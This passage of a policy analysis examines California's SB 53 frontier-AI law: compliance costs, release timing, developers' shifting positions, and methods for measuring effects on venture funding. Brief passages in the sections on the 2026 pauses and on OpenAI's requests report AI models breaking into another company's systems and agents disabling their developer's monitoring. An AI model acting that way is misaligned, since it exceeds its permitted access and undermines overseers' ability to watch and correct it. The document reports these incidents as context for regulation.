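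The closest thing to an independent estimate is for New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) used several large language models to estimate, from the bill's text, how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. A full-time employee works about 2,080 hours a year, so the first-year range is roughly half to one and a third full-time jobs.

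AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* gives hourly wages that can turn those hours into dollars: $56.40 for a mix of office staff, compliance officers and lawyers, and $100.61 for lawyers alone. The first-year cost would then be:

1,070 × $56.40 = about $60,000 at the low end

2,810 × $100.61 = about $283,000 at the high end

The smallest possible large frontier developer has just over $500 million in revenue, so the high figure is:

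$283,000 ÷ $500 million = 0.06%

These numbers are very rough. The draft Rinehart used was stricter than SB 53, with outside audits and a ban on deploying "unreasonably" risky models, which would make the estimate too high for California. But the hours probably cover paperwork and not the testing behind it, and AI developers pay far more than these wages, which would make the estimate too low. Rinehart also warned that official projections of such costs may be too optimistic.

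It is therefore worth checking how wrong the estimate would have to be before it mattered. Suppose the work took ten times as many hours as the highest answer, at $500 an hour:

28,100 × $500 = about $14 million

That would be 2.8% of revenue for a company at the threshold, enough for its managers to notice, but 0.14% for a company with $10 billion in revenue.

Fortune's opinion piece *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) reports a much more alarming figure. PerceptIn, a startup, faced a compliance bill of more than $344,000 per deployment project, over double its research and development costs, and then closed. SB 53 can't have been the cause, because the company closed before the law took effect, about two months before the article appeared on 30 January 2026. The state rules that the article describes also concern matters such as bias in hiring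 tools.

Securities filings might eventually provide better numbers, because companies must disclose costs that matter to investors. SpaceX's initial filing in May 2026 named California's law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act among the regulatory risks facing xAI, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). SpaceX's lawyers evidently thought the law worth mentioning, but companies list risks broadly in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits.

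### Did releases slow down?

There is no visible slowdown in releases after January 2026. The table gives some dated releases from four of the six developers.

| Developer | Before the law took effect | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025), Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Gemini 4 Neon (November 2026) |
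| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Mythos (April 2026, restricted), Fable (by June 2026) |
| Meta | Llama 4 (April 2025) | Muse Spark (April 2026) |

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex eight weeks after GPT-5.2, and the law took effect between the two releases. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Meta went the longest between releases, about a year, but roughly nine months of that came before the law took effect.

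Release counts are a crude measure, since a company can call a small update a new model. They would still show a serious delay, such as a legal review that held up every model for months, but not a delay of a few days.

Federal action also affected access to models in 2026, so any single delay is harder to trace to California. CSIS reports that on 12 June the federal government blocked access to Mythos and Fable for non-US citizens. The same month, the White House set up a voluntary scheme for testing models before release, a step that SB 53 does not include. In July, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer complained that federal testing had begun before the government had decided how it would work (Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*).

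### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra, then unreleased, in August 2026, less than a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face hack. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI had concluded that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and it wanted stronger security controls before continuing. OpenAI later began monitoring all of the model's activity, including its written reasoning, and required an alignment evaluation before wider internal use.

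OpenAI said that stronger security for training and evaluating models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." It was describing engineering work and computing power for its own safeguards, which it adopted after its models had broken into another company. SB 53 does not prescribe any of those measures, so the statement is not evidence of the harm that the law's opponents predicted.

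SB 53 could still have played a small part, because it requires large developers to follow their frameworks, and a framework may include a promise to stop development. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop development when its Preparedness Framework required it. However, the Preparedness Framework is a voluntary policy, separate from the framework OpenAI wrote for regulators.

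Anthropic's pause came later and was broader. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. (Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model.) The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

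This second measure slows releases by a covered California developer, so a count for early 2027 may look worse than the one for 2026. Anthropic chose the pause and gave reasons other than SB 53, so it would be a mistake to blame the law for it.

### How developers' positions changed

| Developer | Position in 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Endorsed SB 53 | Wants tougher state laws |
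| OpenAI | Lobbied against the bill; welcomed part of the final text | Wants the law extended to models in training and testing |
| xAI | No registered position | Its parent company lists the law as a business risk |
| Google and Meta | No registered position | No clear public change |

The final floor analysis lists eight organizations against the bill, all business or trade groups. It names no developer among them, so the evidence of OpenAI's opposition comes from its letter to Newsom and press reports of its lobbying. The analysis may not record every company's position. It omits Anthropic from the bill's supporters, although the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the company as a supporter two days later. Google and Meta may also have had views that they expressed only through trade associations.

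Anthropic changed its mind about whether the law was enough. Cesar Fernandez, who leads its relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that the transparency bills of 2025 were an important start, but that transparency and self-reporting were no longer enough for the most powerful systems. Anthropic is now urging states to pass stricter laws. That is hard to reconcile with a heavy compliance burden, unless Anthropic expects the burden to fall harder on its competitors.

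OpenAI moved further, and in several steps:

- In April 2026 it backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit when people can sue developers over large-scale harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). To qualify, a developer would have to publish safety and transparency reports and must not have acted intentionally or recklessly.
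- On 2 June it proposed a federal law built on SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, in OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Congress would then override state laws on the same risks.
- On 21 August it asked California to amend SB 53. Developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for behavior that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development.
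- On 9 September it endorsed four more California bills. Newsom signed two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a system for independent evaluation and auditing of AI, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

Constantin called OpenAI the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law. The August post described SB 53 as an "important foundation," according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In September, Lehane wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, which is true of 2026 but omits the company's position in 2025.

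The August proposal would cover only incidents that involve another organization's systems, such as an attack like the one on Hugging Face. OpenAI also wants developers to give prompt written notice to the organizations affected. The proposal would not cover agents that disabled monitoring inside their own developer, as OpenAI reported in October.

### The New York and Illinois laws

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state then amended it to match SB 53 more closely, with the same computing and revenue thresholds. Companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them are exempt, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Enforcement doesn't start until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely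 with California*, so there is no evidence yet from New York of what compliance costs.

Illinois enacted SB 315 in mid-2026. It follows the same model but adds yearly independent audits for large frontier developers, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly |
| Standard deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | See note |
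| Who can change the details? | Legislature | Regulators can write rules | See note |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | See note |

(The table's note: the Illinois audit is the main difference that KPMG highlights. The California and New York entries follow the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) and CSIS.)

For a developer that sells nationally, the strictest state's rules largely determine the cost of compliance. The developer will have to meet New York's reporting deadline and pay for Illinois's audit whatever California requires, so repealing SB 53 would save it little once all three laws are in force. Because the laws share definitions and thresholds, complying with the second and third should cost much less than complying with the first.

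Two of the largest developers backed this spread. OpenAI says it has supported the New York and Illinois laws, and Anthropic backed New York's. Outside opinion shifted too. Rinehart's critical article appeared on a website of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favors free markets. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, published in October 2026, called mandated transparency "the right starting point."

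### Why did OpenAI change its position?

OpenAI's concern after its own incident explains the content of its August request well. It made the request a month after disclosing the hack, and the behavior it wanted developers to monitor for closely matched what its models had done. The June blueprint had proposed incident reports only for "deployed models," so the extension to models in training and testing was new. OpenAI also became more willing to let states oversee technical assessments. On 15 July, six days before the disclosure, Lehane wrote that states should not conduct highly technical reviews. In September he endorsed SB 813, though he still preferred that the federal government take the lead. He cited a recent jump in AI capabilities as the reason.

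The incident can't explain why OpenAI accepted SB 53, because the blueprint came seven weeks before the disclosure. A wish for uniform rules fits that change better. Under the strategy OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", states pass matching laws, and Congress then replaces them with a single national standard based on them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the blueprint, describes the plan in similar terms. The plan is also consistent with OpenAI's 2025 letter, which asked California to accept compliance with federal or European commitments. On this reading, OpenAI changed its tactics more than its goal. However, the August request would have made California's law differ from the other two, at least for a while, so a wish for uniformity doesn't fully explain it.

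A less flattering explanation is that stricter rules would hurt OpenAI's competitors more. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control systems company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could create a regulatory "moat" by forcing newer developers to pay for more staff, monitoring and internal reviews. OpenAI had itself argued in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot."

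The argument has some force because OpenAI already pays for these safeguards. A legal requirement would add little to its costs but a lot to the costs of a rival that had not built them.

But ordinary startups would remain exempt. Lehane wrote in September that the national rules OpenAI wants should apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and not to startups or small developers. The rules could hurt the few companies that train very large models without OpenAI's income, and their costs would depend on whether legislators applied the new duties to all frontier developers or only large ones. Kimura also accepted that the safeguards might be necessary even if they helped OpenAI.

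OpenAI's wish for uniform rules is the best-supported motive, since the company stated it repeatedly before and after the hack. The hack probably determined when OpenAI asked for more and what it asked for. An advantage over smaller rivals may have made the request easier to support inside the company, but there is no direct evidence that it motivated the request.

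## How much of this can be attributed to the law?

Nobody can yet say with confidence how much SB 53 changed venture funding in California, or even whether the law increased or reduced it. The available figures make a very large loss of deals unlikely, but a loss of several hundred a year could go undetected. There seem to be no formal studies of SB 53's effect on investment or of how markets reacted when Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

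### The counterfactual

Anyone who says that SB 53 caused a change is comparing California as it is with California as it would have been without the law. Nobody can observe this second California, called the counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it, for example from other states or earlier years.

Record funding therefore doesn't by itself show whether SB 53 increased or reduced investment. California companies had raised about $366 billion by 20 August 2026. If, for example, they would have raised $386 billion without the law, it cost them $20 billion in a record year. If they would have raised only $346 billion without it, the law brought in $20 billion.

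The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), shows how a loss can hide in this way. From 2017 to 2018, the year the GDPR took effect, the number of venture deals in the EU was roughly flat while deals in the US and elsewhere rose by 50%, according to MediaPost's *GDPR Chill*. If EU deals would otherwise have grown as fast, the EU ended up with a third fewer than it would have had:

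1 − (1 ÷ 1.5) = 33%

An observer who looked only at the European totals would have seen no harm.

The companies' earlier policies and the EU's Code of Practice show roughly what safety frameworks the companies would have published without SB 53. There is no comparable record for investment, so the law's effect there is harder to judge.

### Why SB 53 is hard to study

SB 53's heavier duties apply to about six companies, five of which develop their models mainly in California. Three of the six, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, raised 57% of all US venture money in the first half of 2026. Measuring the law's effect on them would require a comparison with similar developers it doesn't cover. But SB 53 applies wherever a developer is based, so any American company large enough to compare with Anthropic is almost certainly covered. Their fundraising is also too irregular to average out, since a single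 Anthropic round moved the Bay Area's share of one quarter's venture funding by 26 percentage points.

There are enough ordinary startups for statistical analysis, but any effect of SB 53 on them would be indirect, and much of it would also reach startups outside California, in cities such as Austin. Comparisons between states can detect only the part of the harm that depends on location. If SB 53 discouraged investment in ambitious AI startups equally everywhere, California's share of deals would not change.

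Investors could also anticipate the law. Wiener announced the stricter draft on 9 July 2025, and the legislature passed the final text on 13 September. Most comparisons count that quarter as "before" the law, so if investors reacted to the July draft, comparing 2026 with 2025 would understate the harm. Using 2024 as the baseline doesn't solve the problem, because investors that year had to consider that SB 1047 might become law. The last year before either bill was 2023, when California's share of deals was only 29.1%. That share rises into the SB 53 period if the comparison starts in 2023 but is flat if it starts in 2024.

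The bill that investors were anticipating also changed before it passed. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, the last amendments limited the frameworks to large developers and narrowed several categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Anyone who had prepared for the July version would have taken the final text as good news. Share prices or valuations could therefore have risen when the law passed, even though it still imposed a cost.

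Finally, SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months, and NVCA's latest quarterly data end in September. Nobody seems to have published a statewide count of 2026 deals. Some rounds that closed in early 2026 also reflect terms that investors agreed to in 2025.

### The AI boom

A confounder is something other than the law that also affects the outcome, and so hides or imitates the law's effect. The AI boom is by far the largest confounder here. It raises California's share of venture dollars, which hides any harm from the law.

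Some of this is simple arithmetic. AI companies took 64.5% of US venture dollars in 2025, according to NVCA's *Artificial Intelligence*, and 86% in the first half of 2026. Crunchbase's figures for 2025 give California 80% of AI funding and 63% of all funding, which implies about 32% of the money that went to other industries:

(63 − 0.645 × 80) ÷ 0.355 = 32%

If California had kept exactly those two shares in 2026, the shift toward AI alone would have lifted its overall share by about ten points:

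0.86 × 80 + 0.14 × 32 = 73%

The calculation is approximate because it mixes two data firms' definitions of AI. But it means more than half of the rise from 63% to about 80% could have happened without investors becoming any keener on California.

If the AI boom ends, the downturn could also be mistaken for an effect of the law. PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026) warns that venture valuations now depend so heavily on AI that disappointing results in the field could pull down the whole market. Such a fall would hit California hardest regardless of its laws.

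AI companies' success could itself lower California's venture funding figures. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has already sold shares to the public, and OpenAI and Anthropic have filed to do the same. Public companies no longer raise venture capital, so these three could disappear from the 2027 totals. Without them, the state's total could fall steeply even if no investor had lost interest in California.

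### Interest rates

Low interest rates tend to increase venture funding. Bonds pay less, so pension funds and other investors look for higher returns, and the profits a young company expects years from now are worth more today. A rate cut could therefore hide harm from SB 53 in California's funding totals, and a rate increase could cause a drop that looks like harm from the law.

Interest rates explain little about 2026, however. According to PitchBook-NVCA, low rates and abundant money lifted valuations broadly in 2021, but AI is now the main force, and rates held steady in the first half of 2026. Startups in every state also face the same national rates, so California's share of investment should respond to them much less than its total does. The share may still respond somewhat, because AI companies with profits far in the future are more sensitive to rates than most.

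### Federal attempts to override state laws

Federal policy could raise or lower the figures. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in mid-2025 and dropped it, according to CSIS. President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025, about three weeks before SB 53 took effect. The order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to restrict federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. California was the most exposed state because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other, as The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported.

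The order did not cancel SB 53. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) notes that federal preemption of the California and New York laws would still generally take an act of Congress. The White House asked for such an act in March 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year override of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

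Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by late October, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported that members had introduced dozens of AI bills. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate but did not expect quick action. *Who gets to regulate AI?* treats a court fight over Colorado's AI law as the test case for federal power. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit against a state AI law on 24 April 2026, and the court suspended enforcement, according to *AI State Legislation*. But the department's argument concerned discrimination and equal protection, which has little bearing on a law about catastrophic risk such as SB 53.

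ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states had kept legislating in the meantime. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) suggests that the order deterred them less than it might have because it exempted some subjects, including child safety and data centers.

If investors expected Washington to override SB 53, they would have given it little weight, and the measured harm would be smaller than that of a law everyone expected to last. Legal uncertainty and the threat to federal funds could have the opposite effect, making California less attractive in a way that could be mistaken for harm from SB 53. The first effect is probably larger for startups, which depend on private investors far more than on federal grants to their state. Gunderson Dettmer's *2026 AI Laws Update* (2026) adds that the order aims to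 lighten the burden of complying with many states' laws, which falls heavily on startups with few compliance staff. That relief would help startups in every state and barely change California's share.

The proposed billionaire tax is another confounder that could imitate harm, since its residency date was the day SB 53 took effect.

### Difference-in-differences

Economists have several methods for estimating a counterfactual. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, describes difference-in-differences as a leading one. Applied to SB 53, it would have three steps:

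1. Measure how much venture funding in California changed after the law.
2. Measure how much it changed over the same period in a control group, such as other states.
3. Subtract the second change from the first. What remains is the estimated effect of the law.

The method assumes that funding in California and the control group would have moved in parallel without the law, and that the law does not affect the control group. The published totals show that the first assumption fails badly for dollar amounts. The table applies the three steps to each year. For 2026, it doubles the first half's funding and uses the Bay Area and Los Angeles to represent California.

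| Change from the year before | California | Other states | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | +$39 billion | +$11 billion | +$28 billion |
| 2025 | +$74 billion | +$30 billion | +$44 billion |
| 2026, at the first-half pace | +$473 billion | +$32 billion | +$441 billion |

Taken literally, the last row means that SB 53 increased California's venture funding by $441 billion a year, which is absurd. The figure is so large because, as the first row shows, the gap between California and other states was already widening before the law existed, and then a few AI developers raised enormous rounds.

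Counting deals would avoid most of that distortion, but the second assumption would still be a problem. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and Massachusetts and Michigan have considered them. Removing those states leaves a weak control group. New York ranked second to California in 2025 with 13.3% of US deals, while Massachusetts and Texas each had less than 6%, according to Axios. Investors can also move money between states. If SB 53 pushed ten deals from California to Texas, the method would produce a gap of 20, because California would have ten fewer deals and Texas ten more.

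A researcher could do without a control group by assuming that California's earlier trend would have continued, a method Johnson calls an interrupted time series. The state's share of venture dollars rose from 46.9% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, or about 6.6 points a year. At that rate, it would reach about 67% in 2026. The actual share through September was at least 71%. The difference is weak evidence of even a mild benefit from the law, because three years of data are far too few to establish a trend, and any effect of the boom would also be counted as an effect of SB 53.

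### Synthetic control

Because no single state resembles California, the synthetic control method compares it with a weighted average of several states. A researcher looks for weights (say, 50% New York, 30% Massachusetts and 20% Washington) that make the average follow California closely for several years before the law. The average then serves as an estimate of California without the law. If the real California falls below it afterward, the gap is the estimated effect. To check that the gap isn't a coincidence, the researcher repeats the exercise for every other state as if it had passed the law, and sees whether California's gap is unusually large by comparison.

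The standard version uses weights that can't be negative and add up to 100%, so the mixture's share of deals can't exceed that of its largest member. California had 31.5% of US deals in 2025, but the mixture could reach at most 13.3%, New York's share.

Researchers can get around this by comparing growth rates instead of levels, but they would still need states whose funding grew like California's before the law, and no other state had OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Leaving out the largest rounds and using only early-stage deals would help. However, New York would probably receive a large weight in that comparison, and it has its own frontier AI law.

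### Event studies

Johnson uses "event study" broadly for research that compares outcomes around the date of a policy. In finance, the term usually means a test of share prices. The researcher picks the day investors learned something new, estimates how a company's shares would normally have moved given the rest of the market that day, and subtracts that estimate from the actual movement to get the "abnormal" return. If this return is larger than the share's usual daily noise, investors probably thought the news mattered.

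The advantage is speed, since prices can react within minutes and an event study needs no year of deal records. But it does need traded shares, a genuine surprise and a day without other important news. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had no publicly traded shares when Newsom signed SB 53. Google, Meta and Microsoft did, but the law's cost is tiny next to their value. Suppose compliance cost a company $14 million a year forever, an extreme figure. At a 10% discount rate, that is worth $140 million today. For a company worth $2 trillion:

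$140 million ÷ $2 trillion = 0.007%

If the company's shares typically move by 1.5% a day for unrelated reasons, the effect would be about 200 times smaller than that noise. The signing was also only a mild surprise, because the legislature had passed the bill two weeks earlier and its text followed the advice of Newsom's working group.

The veto of SB 1047 would make a better event study because the stakes were higher and the governor's decision was the only step left. But the three private developers would again be missing, and the result would measure investors' fear of a bill stricter than SB 53.

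The closest published work is *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), which uses financial news to track seven kinds of AI risk daily. It estimates how strongly each company's shares respond to each kind, then tests whether that sensitivity helps explain returns. It does not test whether one state's law reduced investment. Its underlying theory also suggests that the effect of SB 53 would be hard to detect in such data. Investors can protect themselves against a risk that affects only a few companies by holding shares in many others, so they should not demand extra returns for bearing it. SB 53 is close to that kind of risk because it places serious duties on only about six developers.

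### How large an effect could the data reveal?

California's share of deals is the most useful public measure for ordinary startups because no single round can distort it, but it would miss a fairly large loss.

The first source of error is chance. PitchBook and NVCA estimate that there were 16,348 US venture deals in 2025, and California had 31.5% of them, or about 5,150. If each deal had a 31.5% chance of being in California, like a weighted coin, the state's share would vary slightly from year to year through luck alone. The standard error, a measure of the typical size of that luck, is:

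√(0.315 × 0.685 ÷ 16,348) = 0.36 percentage points

A comparison of two years includes luck in both, which makes the error larger by a factor of √2:

0.36 × √2 = 0.5 percentage points

By this reckoning, a change of more than about one point, twice the standard error, would be unlikely to come from luck.

But the share also changes for real reasons that have nothing to do with SB 53. Between 2023 and 2024 it rose from 29.1% to 31.7%, a change of 2.6 points, or about five times the standard error. No frontier AI law was in force in California in either year. A fall of the same size after SB 53 would therefore be no more remarkable than that rise. In deals it would come to:

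0.026 × 16,348 = 425 deals

425 ÷ 5,150 = 8% of California's total

SB 53 could have raised or lowered the number of deals in California by 425 a year without anyone being able to distinguish the effect from ordinary variation.

To stand out from normal yearly variation, a loss would have to be roughly 600 deals, or 12% of California's total. That would lower the state's share of deals by about 3.7 percentage points, twice the typical yearly change. The only two recent changes, a rise of 2.6 points and a fall of 0.2 points, suggest a typical change of about 1.8 points (the square root of the average of their squares). Two changes are very little to base an estimate on, and a longer series might show that the share is usually steadier.

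Quarterly figures are even noisier. The Bay Area's share of deals was about 1.2 percentage points lower in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first three quarters of 2025. With 3,653 deals in the later period and about 12,000 in the earlier one, the standard error of that difference is about 0.8 points, so chance alone could plausibly explain the drop.

### The GDPR as a comparison

The GDPR, which the EU adopted in April 2016 and began enforcing on 25 May 2018, was much better suited to this kind of research, and economists have had more success with it.

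| | GDPR | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Organizations that handle EU residents' personal data | Developers of the largest AI models |
| Ordinary startups | Often covered | Almost all exempt |
| Maximum fine | €20 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever is greater | $1 million per violation |
| Time from adoption to effect | 25 months | 3 months |
| Obvious control group | The US, with a large venture market | Other states, all much smaller than California |

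*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) used Crunchbase data on 21,726 deals from July 2017 to September 2018. It counted weekly deals in 24 EU countries and in the US states, separating health and finance companies from other technology companies. It then estimated how far EU deals fell relative to US deals after the GDPR took effect, controlling for lasting differences between places and industries, events that affected everyone in a given week, and local conditions such as unemployment and interest rates.

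The US was a reasonable control group because the average deal was about $22 million in both groups, and the researchers found no sign that the number of deals had been diverging before May 2018. In California, however, venture dollars were already diverging from the comparison group before SB 53.

Their main estimate was a 17.6% drop in the weekly number of EU deals. When they left out May because some effects seemed to begin a few weeks early, the estimate rose to 22.8%. A different statistical model gave a drop of only 9%. Even with a good control group, reasonable choices about the analysis more than doubled the estimate.

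The later, published version covered January 2014 to April 2019 and found 26.1% fewer monthly deals relative to the US, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The drop was about 31% for companies that relied more on data, and the effects were larger in the first six months than in the next six. This pattern makes the GDPR a more convincing cause, because a general European slowdown would not obviously affect data-reliant companies more than others.

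Investors' anticipation of the GDPR was a limited problem for measuring its effects. The abstract of the published article *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* reports considerably smaller effects between the law's adoption in 2016 and its start in 2018 than afterward. For companies that sell to consumers, however, deals had already fallen significantly after adoption. Investors in California had only three months between SB 53's signing and its start, so the effects of the two are much harder to separate.

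The first version of the GDPR study had only about four months of data from after the GDPR took effect, so SB 53's short history is a smaller obstacle than its lack of a control group.

### Later challenges to the GDPR estimates

Jia and colleagues acknowledged that money might have moved from Europe to the US. In that case their estimate would exaggerate the loss, since each relocated deal would count twice. If investors had instead become reluctant everywhere, the estimate would be too low.

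A follow-up study by an overlapping team used data on 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019, including who led each one. According to *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, EU deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to US deals, while deals by EU investors showed no statistically significant decline. The American pullback also eased over time, apparently because investors adapted. Much of the harm therefore seems to have come from foreign investors who found the new rules hard to judge from a distance.

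A large effect from SB 53 is less likely because many of the venture firms that fund California startups are based in the state and know its politics well.

A revised version, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), adds a third comparison, between industries that depend more on data and those that depend less. This helps to rule out causes that affected all European companies. In the European industries that depend more on data, funding rounds with American but no European investors fell by a relative 19.2%.

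Johnson also points out that many companies did not fully comply with the GDPR at first and that enforcement varied by country. The estimates therefore reflect the law as companies and regulators applied it, which may differ from the law as written. The same would be true of a study of SB 53 in 2026, when no court had yet ruled on a breach of a safety framework.

### Could SB 53 have had an effect as large as the GDPR's?

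Probably not. If California had lost 26% of its deals and other states had lost none, the loss would have been about 1,340 deals, and the state's share would have fallen by six points:

(5,150 − 1,340) ÷ (16,348 − 1,340) = 25.4%

The same calculation would lower the combined share of the Bay Area and Los Angeles from 28.6% in 2025 to about 23%. Their actual share in the second quarter of 2026 was 27.1%. A GDPR-sized loss could fit that figure only if something else, such as the AI boom, would otherwise have raised their share by several points. California's share rose 2.6 points in 2024, so such an increase is possible, but it would have had to be considerably larger than that and coincide with the law.

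### What data would allow a real test?

Some of the necessary data already exist, but the public reports combine them too heavily. A convincing study would need:

- **Monthly deal records by state since at least 2022**, with each company's location, stage and industry. The GDPR researchers got similar records from Crunchbase. A longer series would also show how much California's share normally varies.
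- **First financings by state, separately for AI and other companies.** PitchBook publishes only the national number.
- **A measure of exposure to the law.** A startup that trains its own large models is much more likely to come under SB 53 one day than one that builds on another company's model. If fear of future duties deters investors, the first kind should lose more funding, and more so in California if location matters. This would allow a three-way comparison like the one Jin and colleagues used.
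- **Investors' and founders' reasons**, from surveys that also include companies that chose other states. Asking only companies that left California would miss those that stayed and those that moved in.
- **Compliance costs and release dates from the covered developers**, including the date on which each model was technically ready. The gap between that date and the release would show whether SB 53's paperwork delayed anything.

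The spread of similar laws could make it easier as well as harder to isolate SB 53's effect. Johnson notes that earlier privacy research benefited from rules taking effect at different times in different places. New York begins enforcing its law in January 2027, so a researcher could check whether New York's share of exposed AI startups changes then, as California's might have a year earlier. This would test only the effect of a state's reputation, because both laws apply to developers based elsewhere.

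A federal override could provide an even better test. If Congress suspended state AI laws for three years, opponents' predictions imply that California's share of exposed startups would recover. The AI boom alone could not easily explain a share that fell after SB 53 and rose after the suspension.
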